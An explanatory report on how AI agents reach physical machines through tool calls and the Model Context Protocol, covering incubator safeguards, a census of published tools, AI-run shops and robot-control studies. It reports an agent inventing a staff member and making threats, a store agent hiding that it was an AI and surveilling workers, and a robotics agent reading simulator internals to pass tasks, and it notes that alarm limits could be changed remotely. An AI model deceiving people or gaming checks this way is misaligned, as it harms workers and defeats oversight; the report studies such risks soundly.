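# AI agents, external tools and the route to physical action

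## How a tool call becomes a physical event

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling external tools and reading the results. The model itself produces only text, and the tools connect that text to other systems. One tool may search a database, another may send an email, and some control machines that heat, pump or move things. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) sorted about 177,000 published tools by their direct impact. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Stein's examples of action tools include ones that edit files and ones that steer drones.

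A physical event here means a change that a machine makes in the material world, such as a valve opening or a chamber growing warmer. Engineers call the part that produces the change, such as a motor, valve or heater, an actuator. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, uses the term operational technology for the programmable systems that monitor or control such equipment, including industrial control systems. Several layers of software and hardware usually lie between a model's text and an actuator, and any of them can stop a request.

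### The tool call

A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and other software checks and carries out. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The developer of an application first describes each tool with a name, an explanation of what it does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments it accepts. The application sends these descriptions to the model with the user's message.

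A tool call in the model's reply contains the name of a tool and values for its arguments. The application reads those values, runs the operation and sends the model a new request with the conversation so far and the result. The model then writes another tool call or a final answer. The loop continues until the model stops calling tools or something else ends it, such as a limit on output length.

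The model never receives the code behind a tool. Its information about a machine comes only from the tool's description, the results that calls return, and its training. If the description omits that an instrument needs an hour to warm up, the loop will not supply that fact. Each call also requires a round trip between the application and the model, and the delay matters little for a slow machine but a great deal for a fast one.

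### One standard in place of many connections

The guide describes an arrangement between one application and one model. Connecting many applications to many outside systems is a separate problem, which developers mostly solved case by case until late 2024. When Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, it criticized the need to build a custom connection for every new data source. Connecting five AI applications to twenty laboratory instruments this way could require a hundred separate connectors. If they all follow one standard, each application and each instrument needs only one connector, or twenty-five in total.

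IBM's *What is Model Context Protocol (MCP)?* likens the standard to a USB-C port, which fits many kinds of device. As IBM points out, MCP does not decide when or why an agent calls a tool; the model does.

Anthropic handed MCP to a fund under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. By then, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported the standard as well as Claude, according to the project that maintains it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In July 2026 the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the figure leaves little doubt that the standard is widely used.

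Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat program or a laboratory's scheduling software. It manages the exchange with the model, keeps the conversation history, applies permissions and handles the user's consent. The host contains one or more clients, each of which exchanges messages with exactly one server. The server offers a set of tools and translates each call into commands the underlying system accepts.

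Before any call, the client fetches the server's list of tools, with their names, descriptions and schemas. A server may add notes on how a tool behaves. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat those notes as untrusted unless they trust the server. A malicious server could label a destructive tool as harmless.

Servers get only the information they need, while the full conversation stays with the host. This protects the user's privacy but has a drawback when the server controls a machine. An incubator's server, for example, may have no way to check whether a request for 44 °C is what the experiment calls for or a mistake by the model.

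### A request to an incubator

A laboratory incubator is a cabinet that holds cell cultures or microbes at a steady temperature. The German manufacturer INHECO publishes the commands for one of its incubators in the *SCILA Firmware Command Set* (2021), so a request can be traced from an agent to the commands the incubator receives. The example below uses INHECO's commands and limits, but the agent, the MCP server and the researcher are invented.

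Suppose the incubator is at 37 °C and a researcher types, "Set the incubator to 30 °C for the yeast plates." The host has already fetched the server's list of two tools, one to read the temperature and one to set it. (Anthropic uses the same pair to illustrate the commands in its planned standard for instruments.) The model writes a tool call containing the name of the second tool and the number 30, but this has not yet affected the incubator.

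The host checks whether its settings allow this tool. If the laboratory requires confirmation, the host shows the researcher the request and waits. The client then passes the call to the server, which checks the argument and turns the call into INHECO's SetTemperature command with a target of 30.

The request then reaches the device controller, the small computer inside the incubator. The controller accepts SetTemperature only in certain operating states and only for targets between 15 and 45 °C. If the command passes these checks, the controller stores the new target, which INHECO estimates takes about a second. The physical event is the slow change in chamber temperature that follows. The controller manages this change without the language model, comparing the measured temperature with the target until they agree.

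The reply travels back the same way. INHECO's controller answers SetTemperature with a return code but no measurement, so the server can truthfully report only that the controller accepted the command. To learn what happened in the chamber, the agent has to call the reading tool, which returns the current temperature, the target, and whether temperature control is on.

INHECO's sample reply shows why the extra call is worth making. It reports a chamber at 28.16 °C, a target of 37 °C and temperature control switched off, so the controller has a target but is doing nothing to reach it. SetTemperature has an optional second field that turns control on or off, and if the sender leaves it empty, the previous state remains. A carelessly written server could therefore report success to the agent while the chamber drifts towards room temperature. The controller can warn of a large gap between the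 target and measured temperatures, and INHECO advises telling the user about this warning, but laboratory software can ignore warnings.

### Where the request can fail

Suppose instead that the model writes 80 where the researcher wanted 30. The first obstacle is a permission setting. The laboratory may have given this agent only the reading tool, and an MCP server can leave out of its list any tool the caller isn't authorized to use. Some instruments also have their own remote-control setting. Memmert's *Operating manual INplus IFplus* (2024), which covers a different family of incubators, lists four options: off, read-only and two modes that allow writing. Permission settings protect against unintended uses, including those caused by prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. But permission to set the temperature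 usually covers 80 °C as well as 30 °C.

Human approval can catch a request that the settings allow but that is wrong in the circumstances, because the researcher knows, for example, that there is yeast in the cabinet. The first version of Model Context Protocol (2024) stated that there "SHOULD" always be a person able to deny a tool call, and the 2026 specification keeps the sentence. In technical standards "should" marks a recommendation, so a host that never asks anyone for confirmation can still comply. Servers, however, are required to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Since July 2026 a server has also had a standard way to reply, in the middle of a call, that it needs further input. The incubator's server could use this to require confirmation for any change of more than five degrees, although it would rely on the host to ask a person. A person who has already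 approved forty such requests that morning may not read the next one closely.

The controller then checks that the requested temperature is within the machine's range. INHECO's controller would reject 80 °C, but Memmert's incubators accept settings from 20 to 80 °C, so the same mistake would pass. A range check keeps the machine within its design limits but does not protect the contents. INHECO's controller allows 44 °C, for example, and human cells, which grow at about 37 °C, would not survive long at that temperature.

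Under the Model Context Protocol specification, software that refuses a tool call should return a message such as "value out of range" to the model, so that it can correct the arguments and try again. This is useful when the model has made a mistake, but it also means that a refusal at this stage need not stop an agent working towards the wrong goal, which could arrive at 45 °C after a few tries.

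The last obstacle is a hardware cut-out. Memmert's incubators have a separate temperature sensor for monitoring. When the chamber passes a set limit, the electronic monitor either takes over regulation or shuts off the heating, depending on the owner's choice. There is also a mechanical limiter, which permanently switches off the heating if the electronics fail and the chamber exceeds its factory-set maximum by about 20 °C. The limiter responds only to heat, so it protects against a bad instruction as well as a broken controller. The yeast is long dead by the time it trips, but it saves the cabinet and perhaps the room.

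An agent could override some of these protections more easily than others. One of Memmert's two writing modes is called "Write + Alarm", which suggests that remote software can also change the alarm limits. If so, the electronic monitor would offer little protection against an agent with access to this mode, though the mechanical limiter would still work.

### Six conditions

The example yields six conditions that determine whether a tool call leads to a physical event and how far the effect can go. The list and its order are original to this report, and later sections use the list to compare cases.

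| Condition | Question to ask of a case |
|---|---|
| Connection | Does a working path run from the model to the actuator? |
| Permission | Do the settings and credentials allow this agent to make this call? |
| Ability | Does the agent have the skill and the speed that the task needs? |
| Independent safety limits | Does hardware or separate software enforce a limit that the agent cannot change? |
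| Human approval | Must a person confirm the action before the machine carries it out? |
| Means to stop | Can someone halt the action after it has begun, and does it stay halted? |

An agent must have connection, permission and ability before it can bring about an intended physical effect. The other conditions restrain an agent that already has those three. The conditions are ordered for analysis rather than by time, since approval normally comes before a controller's range check.

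Running the incubator takes little ability, because the agent only has to choose one number and the chamber responds slowly. How able an agent is depends heavily on the control interface, the level at which a model commands a machine. INHECO's interface takes a target temperature and leaves the heater to the controller. A robot's interface might take a command such as "walk forward", or it might take the force for each motor many times a second, which is faster than a language model can usually manage through tool calls. An agent that is quite able with commands like "walk forward" may be useless at setting motor forces. It may also lack the physical understanding to notice that a reading makes no sense.

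Stopping a command is different from stopping the heating it starts. No other command can interrupt INHECO's SetTemperature, but this matters little because the operation lasts a second and a new target can follow at once. To stop the heating in an emergency, Memmert tells users to press the main switch and pull the plug. When the power returns, however, a Memmert incubator in remote-control mode restores its earlier settings and continues any programme that someone started remotely. INHECO's incubator returns to a target of 37 °C. A person who cuts the power because of an agent's mistake therefore has to know which kind of machine it is and, with the Memmert, correct the setting as well.

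Designers often keep the emergency stop separate from the channel that carries ordinary data. The OPC Foundation's *OPC 40082-1*, an industrial standard for exchanging data with temperature control devices, leaves out safety signals such as the emergency stop. An agent with access only to the standard's own functions could not send or suppress an emergency-stop signal.

### Advising, supervising and commanding

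How much each condition matters depends on the agent's role. In the advising role, the agent recommends and a person acts. The agent might read the incubator's log and suggest 30 °C, and the researcher would then set the temperature at the machine. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) writes that the model lists the steps "and you become its hands". The agent needs no action tool because a person carries out every physical step, but a person who follows each suggestion without thinking adds little protection.

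In the supervising role, the agent sets targets and watches results while a conventional controller runs the equipment from moment to moment. The incubator request works this way. The controller can keep holding 30 °C if the model is slow or the connection drops, and it checks that every target the agent sends is within range.

An agent commands a machine directly when its output determines what the actuator does, with no controller working out the details. In the incubator, the agent would switch the heater on and off by tool call and read the thermometer in between. If the model paused for a minute after switching the heater on, the heater would stay on for that minute. Speed and independent limits matter much more in this arrangement than in the other two.

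The same model can fill any of these roles, and sometimes changing a single setting moves it from one to another. An agent that prepares a temperature change and waits for a click is close to an adviser. If the click is no longer required, the agent supervises the incubator with the same tools. Stein similarly argues that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, not on which tools it has. One of Stein's examples is Claude Code, a programming agent with a mode that skips its permission prompts.

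## What agents can reach through published tools and payments

Stein's March 2026 study of 177,436 tools on 19,388 MCP servers gives a rough picture of what agents can reach. Most of the tools deal with software, and few belong to fields that run heavy machinery. But an agent that can send messages and arrange payment can bring about a physical event without a machine interface, by having a person do the work.

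### How Stein counted the tools

Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and that at least one user had starred, and added more from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Stein removed duplicates and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. The list of tools comes from each server's public description, so it omits private software that a company uses to connect an agent to its own plant. Stein treats the total as a lower bound.

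The same model sorted the tools by direct impact (perception, reasoning or action) and by field of work, using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. It also classified each server as general-purpose or narrow. To test the results, 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples of 100 items without seeing the model's labels. Their labels matched the model's 81% of the time for direct impact, 78% for field of work and 72% for generality.

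Percentages like these can overstate how well a classifier performs. Someone who answered "software" for every tool would match the model about two times in three. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.7 for direct impact, but only about 0.3 for generality and for a server's field of work. The division between tools that read and tools that act is therefore fairly reliable, and the other two classifications are less so.

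Usage is harder to measure, because only the companies that run agents can see how often the agents call a tool. Stein used download counts from NPM and PyPI, the standard public stores of JavaScript and Python packages, which had records for 3,854 of the servers. A download only shows that someone installed a server, and an agent may then call it a thousand times or never. Each installation also counts as one use of every tool on the server. The figures miss servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors inside products such as Claude's app, because neither needs a download. Thirteen servers account for 79% of the NPM downloads, so one popular package can move the totals. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

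### From reading to acting

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Yet action tools make up only 36% of published tools, while perception tools, which read information, make up 51%. Most of the growth in action tool downloads came from tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. Because downloads are so concentrated, a handful of these packages probably explains much of the shift.

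Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools in Stein's sample and 90% of server downloads. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) later extracted a much larger set of 1,328,233 tools from the source code of servers listed on 17 marketplaces. Their paper, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, reports that 85% serve fields other than software development. The samples differ, but the results probably diverge mainly because the studies classified tools differently. Stein matched each tool to a work task, and the IT category is broad enough to include search tools. Tang and colleagues built their categories from the tools themselves, with separate domains for finance, media and healthcare.

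Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) reaches a conclusion closer to Stein's. Cohere collected 696,291 tools in May 2026 and found that computing accounts for most of those that match any occupation. On a stricter test, only 2.6% could carry out a recorded work task from start to finish. Of 923 US occupations, 419 had no tools. Cohere's explanation is that specialised work is harder to automate where it is physical or interpersonal, and easier where people already do it through software.

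### Tools for machines

The NIST taxonomy that Stein used lists "physical extensions" as one of seven kinds of action tool, alongside others such as computer use, running code and phone calls. Its examples are a robotic arm, laboratory tools in a factory setting, and a robot in an open environment. Stein charts the class's share of downloads, but the paper's tables give no count of its tools. The nearest printed counts are by field of work. Industrial and agricultural processes have 59 servers with 664 tools, or about 0.4% of the total, and energy and power systems have 19 servers with 199 tools. Each field received less than 1% of downloads.

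These counts are only a rough guide to physical reach. A tool that reads a factory's production log counts as industrial even though it moves nothing, while a tool for a laboratory robot would probably count as science. The classification is also least certain for rare classes, since a random sample of 100 tools might contain no robot arm. When the checkers' and the model's labels matched on a tool's direct impact, they also matched on its exact kind 85% of the time, so both labels matched for about 69% of tools.

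Even a small share of published tools can control a lot of equipment, because a laboratory needs only one working server. *Agentic AI for Scalable and Robust Optical Systems Control* (2026) describes a system with 64 MCP tools for eight kinds of optical device. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes a laboratory server with more than 40 tools. Read-only tools run automatically, while tools that change something need the user's approval. The server's developers demonstrated an agent using it in simulated laboratories.

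Stein estimated how serious the possible actions are using an O\*NET survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Most action tools belong to occupations in the middle of the scale, such as computer systems administration. A few servers are high-stakes, including those for drone navigation, medication management, tax filing and drafting legal documents. Even these usually handle the less serious parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. The score is based on the occupation rather than the tool, so a harmless scheduling aid for surgeons would rank high. It also measures the weight of decisions in general, which makes it a poor guide to physical danger.

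### Why a browser is harder to govern than a wallet

Stein calls a tool narrow if it works in a constrained environment, such as one company's software, and general-purpose if it gives access to an unconstrained one, such as the web. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the period, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads included the ability to act.

A narrow tool does one known thing, so an organisation that doesn't want its agent to send cryptocurrency can block the transfer tool, and an auditor can tell from the tool's description what it permits. A browser tool, by contrast, lets an agent click, type and open pages. Depending on the page, a click might download a file the agent needs, install malware or confirm an order for a tonne of sand, and a permission setting that allows clicking allows all three.

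The usual safeguard is to ask the user for approval. Claude Code, for instance, lets users permit or block specific tools in advance, but requires review of riskier general ones, such as fetching data from websites. Stein expects these reviews to become burdensome as general-purpose tools spread, and suggests permissions that depend on the context of each tool call. For consequential actions, such as large transfers or legal registrations, developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate, whichever tool the agent uses.

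A browser also lets an agent reach equipment that nobody has written a tool for. Some devices have a control page meant for people, which an agent with a browser and the password could also use. Stein's method would record the download of a browser server but nothing about the device. Stein acknowledges that the method can count general-purpose tools but cannot classify what agents do with them.

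Narrow tools are easy to replace. Tang and colleagues found at least one functional alternative for 98.5% of tools, and 18 tools that send email through Gmail. Blocking one tool achieves little, so a list of permitted tools works better than a list of forbidden ones. New tools are also becoming easier to make. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. An agent that can write its own connector doesn't depend on published tools, and Stein concedes that counting published tools would then no longer be useful.

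### Tools that pay

Money is also a general-purpose tool, because it can buy goods and labour that no server offers. Stein used a model to grade servers by how far they can take a payment. Servers in the lowest grade can only display invoices or past payments. Those in the second grade can create a payment link or request for someone else to complete. Third-grade servers can pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, and those in the top grade can transfer money directly, for example from a cryptocurrency wallet. Six checkers agreed with the model's grading 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42.

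The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This increase of about 34 times was roughly in line with the growth in published tools of every kind, which multiplied about 36 times over the same months. Stein, who carried out the work in collaboration with the Bank of England, points to a more concerning trend towards direct payment in cryptocurrency, where regulators have less oversight and payers have fewer ways to reverse a mistake. Finance was also the only area where high-stakes occupations had clearly more action tools than the overall pattern predicted.

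None of this is counted as physical action in the statistics. Stein's instructions to the classifying model put executing a trade under software extensions. If an agent paid a courier to move a parcel, that would be counted there too, or perhaps under phone calls and messages, even though the parcel would physically move.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* shows how an agent can act through people. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service.

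The agent's tools were a web search, a notebook, the Slack channel, control of the checkout prices and an email tool. None of these could move goods. The instructions told the agent that staff at Andon Labs would restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee, and that it could ask them questions for free. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without disclosing this to the agent. The email tool could not send real emails, so every order went to people who knew about the experiment, and they supplied the goods, carried them to the office and put them on the shelves.

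Much of the stock was ordinary, such as soft drinks, crisps and citrus fruit. Then an employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others followed, and the agent began to stock what it called "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without looking up what the items cost. Buying a large number of cubes, which it then sold at a loss, caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

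The other failures were also commercial. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Employees talked it into giving out discount codes and free goods. It announced that it would stop offering the codes, but started again within days. Staff immediately tried to order sensitive items and get instructions for making harmful substances, but the agent refused.

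On 31 March, the agent described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body, so it could not make the deliveries, but an agent with a working email account and control of its own payments could have hired another restocking service.

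### What repaired the shop

Anthropic's second-phase report on *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a shop that mostly made money. In this phase, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, check suppliers' prices in a web browser and send customers a payment link before it ordered anything. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business also opened in New York and London.

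Anthropic counts making the agent follow set procedures among the changes that helped most. Its staff instructed the agent to research the price and delivery time of a new product before making an offer. Prices went up and waits grew longer, but both became realistic. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because the models, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, and customers were growing tired of haggling.

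A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but refunds tripled. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. This is a weakness in any plan to have one copy of a model approve another's actions. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other branded goods, was more successful, and Anthropic credits the clear division of work.

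The agent could not make purchases itself at any point, so it had to check with a person before buying. People also caught mistakes that neither agent noticed. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such deals. When someone reported shoplifting, the agent tried to recruit that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that the agent had no authority to hire anyone.

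That offer is the closest Project Vend came to an agent hiring a person on its own account. The agent could make the offer through a chat channel and lacked only permission, but nothing in the software appears to have enforced that restriction. Anthropic had also added no new defences against manipulation, and it gave the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal for a harder test. According to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), people at the newspaper quickly manipulated the agent.

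### Shops and cafés with hired staff

In 2026 Andon Labs gave its agents that permission. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and left the rest to an agent called Luna. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. The company told blooloop, a trade publication, that the shop has human staff "because Luna knew that she needed them". Luna posted job listings, interviewed candidates by phone and chose whom to hire.

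The two full-time workers are formally employed by Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, according to Fortune (2026). The agent selects and directs them, but a company that can be held accountable in court remains responsible for them. Andon Labs chose this arrangement. An agent that paid strangers for single errands might leave them without an employer that could be held accountable in this way.

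Hiring people raised problems that running a vending machine does not. Luna didn't tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account. A person who doesn't know that the employer's representative is a machine has less reason to question an odd instruction. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI incident entry, adds that the agent made false statements about the shop, monitored employees and, because of a system error, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The OECD marks that summary as AI-generated, so its details need some caution. Much of the other information comes from Andon Labs, which has an interest in publicity.

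The company's café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, is the clearest example of staff acting as a safeguard. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week of inventory, when the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When told that nobody could cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas knew the kitchen and were there in person, so they could refuse to put eggs in the oven, but they could not stop an order that had already arrived. They ended up putting the agent's odder purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

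## Language models that operate robots

The agent that ran Project Vend's shop needed people to lift and carry. In August 2025, Anthropic tried robots instead. For *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day in a warehouse programming four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball. Four of them, picked at random, worked with Claude, while the others could use only the internet and each other's help.

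Both teams started by operating the robot with the manufacturer's hand controller to get familiar with it. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to write a program that let the robot find and fetch the ball on its own.

The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the Claude team took about half as long. The widest gap was in the first step, connecting to the robot. There are several ways to connect, and incorrect advice online led the team without Claude to give up on the easiest one. It still had no connection by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself, although the Claude team's robot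 could find the ball, walk up to it and push it around.

Claude's help also had drawbacks. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, but some of it was a distraction, and the team without Claude finished its steering program sooner. The study is very small, covering two teams on one day. All eight participants use Claude daily at work, so the four who had to work without it were probably more disoriented than people who had never used it would have been.

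At one point the Claude team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, when the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser, who was within arm's reach, grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. The people on the team had made the arithmetic mistake, and the command itself was valid, like the 44 °C setting on the incubator.

### The same tasks without a team

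Before the experiment, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone. The model got stuck connecting to the robot, as did the team without Claude. Less than a year later, in the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.7.

Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to do the four tasks that both teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Only the team with Claude had completed a fifth task, detecting the ball. With that task included, Opus 4.7 took about 12 minutes and the team 264. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as that team, and much of its code worked the first time.

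A researcher still plugged the laptop into the robot and typed the first prompt, and throughout the work approved commands and each move to the next task. The comparison leaves out the tasks that involved the hand controller, which a model cannot hold.

Retrieving the ball failed again. Opus 4.7 could walk the robot behind the ball and line it up, but had poor control when it tried to knock the ball back to the start. People using the hand controller had managed this after some practice, by watching where the ball went and correcting the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, which showed that the robot was capable of it.

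In all of these tasks, the robot could already walk, so the model only had to specify where it should go, not how to move its legs.

### Four ways to command a robot

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested twelve models from five companies on several robot bodies. The simplest were toy systems from control theory, such as a pendulum that the model has to keep upright. The harder ones were simulations of a robot dog with 12 joints, a humanoid with 29, and a robot arm on a fixed base. The paper also reports informal trials on a real robot dog, the Unitree Go2 used in Project Fetch.

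The study's main variable was the control interface. The four interfaces differ in how much of the movement the model has to work out itself.

| Control interface | What the model supplies | A result from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Each motor force or hand movement, one step at a time | The arm completed 0 to 5.5% of kitchen tasks, depending on the model |
| Programmatic control | A Python program that then runs the robot | Several models balanced the robot dog for nearly two seconds |
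| Reinforcement learning | Rewards and settings for training a new controller by trial and error | No model got the humanoid to stand up |
| Pretrained policy | High-level commands to an existing controller | The best model scored 54 out of 100 at navigating with the robot dog |

A pretrained policy is a separate neural network that turns a command such as "forward at this speed" into coordinated joint movements. These policies are widely available for commercial robot dogs, so an agent that gains access to one of these robots will often not need to solve the hard problem of coordinating the robot's joints.

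The humanoid was the hardest body to control. No model ever stood it up from a collapsed position, whether by commanding the motors, writing a program or training a controller, though newer models were better at keeping it balanced once it was upright. The robot dog was easier, but the results were fragile. Claude Opus 4.6 never got it up when the starting positions included lying on its back.

For the arm, "direct control" meant that the model gave seven numbers describing how the hand should move, turn and grip, rather than setting motor forces. Other software then moved the joints. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never the positions of the objects. The tasks were instructions such as "put the plate on the stove". Claude Mythos Preview, generally the strongest model in the study, had the highest success rate at 5.5%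 (11 of 200 attempts). Several models never succeeded.

Many of the failures came late in the task. Newer models were much more likely than older ones to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it before something went wrong. The models also seemed to have more trouble working out where things were than seeing them. Berman and colleagues gave them a cursor they could move over the gripper camera's image to identify the object at that point and get its distance. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Overlays that coloured the whole scene by distance made almost no difference.

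### Working through a pretrained policy

Success rates on the arm rose sharply when the models could work with a vision-language-action model (VLA). Engineers make a VLA by training a language model further on recordings of robot movements, so that it turns camera images and an instruction directly into motions. At each step, the VLA proposed a movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it.

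A general language model helps a specialised VLA most on tasks that the VLA cannot do alone. On familiar tasks, every language model that supervised the VLA made the results worse, some of them much worse. Mythos Preview reduced performance more than two older Claude models did because it overruled the VLA too often. On three new tasks that the VLA could not complete at all, the stronger models noticed that its proposals were failing, and Mythos Preview completed a significant portion of the attempts.

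The model controlled the robot dog by giving the policy a speed and direction, and it occasionally received a picture from the front camera. On eleven navigation tasks, Mythos Preview's best score was 54 and Opus 4.6's was about 40. The models could cross a room to a marked table, but they lost track of where they were in longer tasks. Every model did better when told which way the robot was facing. Practice also helped in an L-shaped corridor, where models could plan the whole route in advance after a few trial runs. On a harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded in any of twenty practice runs.

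The trials on the real robot dog were too few for statistics, but they show how these failures can look in an office. Opus 4.6 misjudged a small bin straight ahead as safely to one side, and the robot walked into it, caught a leg and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, made the robot charge at its target's reflection in a glass door. Somebody stopped the robot in both cases. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors.

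### Eighty-three commands a second

Even the low scores for direct control of legs overstate what the models could do in real time, because the models issue commands too slowly. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time takes a command roughly every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

- In 2.5 seconds, the robot needs about 83 × 2.5 ≈ 208 commands.
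- In 5 seconds, it needs 83 × 5 = 415 commands.

The model is therefore 200 to 400 times too slow, and extended reasoning widens the gap. At a high reasoning setting, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn. A legged robot would need about 1,250 to 5,000 commands in that time, and one that started to topple would hit the floor long before the first command arrived.

To measure skill rather than speed, the experimenters paused the simulator while the model worked out each command, then advanced it by one step. Two simulated seconds of balance require about 166 commands, which take the models 7 to 14 minutes to produce. A real robot can't freeze in mid-air while it waits, so the direct-control scores indicate how a much faster model might perform.

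Faster models will narrow the gap, but they may not close it for a model in a distant data centre, because the whole exchange would have to fit into 12 milliseconds and the round trip over the internet alone can take longer than that.

### Why arms and scripts escape the problem

An arm bolted to a bench does not fall over, so if the model takes ten seconds to respond, the arm holds its position and the plate stays where it was. The experimenters therefore let the simulator run while the models controlled the arm. Slow responses lengthen the task but do not usually ruin it. Berman and colleagues point out that a stationary arm controlled by a language model is already plausible in laboratory automation and light manufacturing.

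A robot arm that holds still while it waits for the model avoids the problem of delay only if the scene stays still too. If a cup starts to roll or someone reaches across the bench, the model cannot respond until it receives its next picture. A limit on the arm's speed and force that works independently of the model has to apply during the seconds between pictures.

Another way to avoid the delay is to have the model write a script in advance, and the script then sends commands at whatever rate the robot needs. Opus 4.7 used this method in Project Fetch. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) applied it to simulated arms. Its agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, wrote a script, ran it, checked what went wrong and revised it. The agent eventually solved 84.9% of 120 tasks from the collection that Berman and colleagues also used.

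That figure is far better than 5.5%, but the agent worked under much easier conditions. It received the exact position of every object, whereas Berman and colleagues' models had to judge positions from pictures. It could also keep trying until it succeeded or gave up. Finding a working script took 2 to 25 minutes on average, depending on the type of task. Scripts failed completely at fitting a peg into a hole, which needs corrections within milliseconds and more accuracy than the agent's step-by-step commands could achieve.

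The quality of a script also depends on the commands available to the model. *CaP-Bench*, a benchmark with more than 100 manipulation tasks, measures how well language models write robot control code. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*, models do poorly when they have only basic commands. The benchmark's developers then built an agent that used only the basic commands but gave the model more support. It matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

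A person can read a script before it runs, which is harder to do with a stream of motor commands. But a script can still fail in situations its author didn't foresee, as it did when the robot dog nearly hit the table. Tsui and colleagues also warn that an agent rewarded for success will use any available method to achieve it. In one simulated task, their agent read the simulator's internal data, and in another it tried final positions one after another until one worked. For real robots, they recommend a separate safety supervisor that limits the workspace, speed, force and number of retries.

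### GPT-6 Astra and later models

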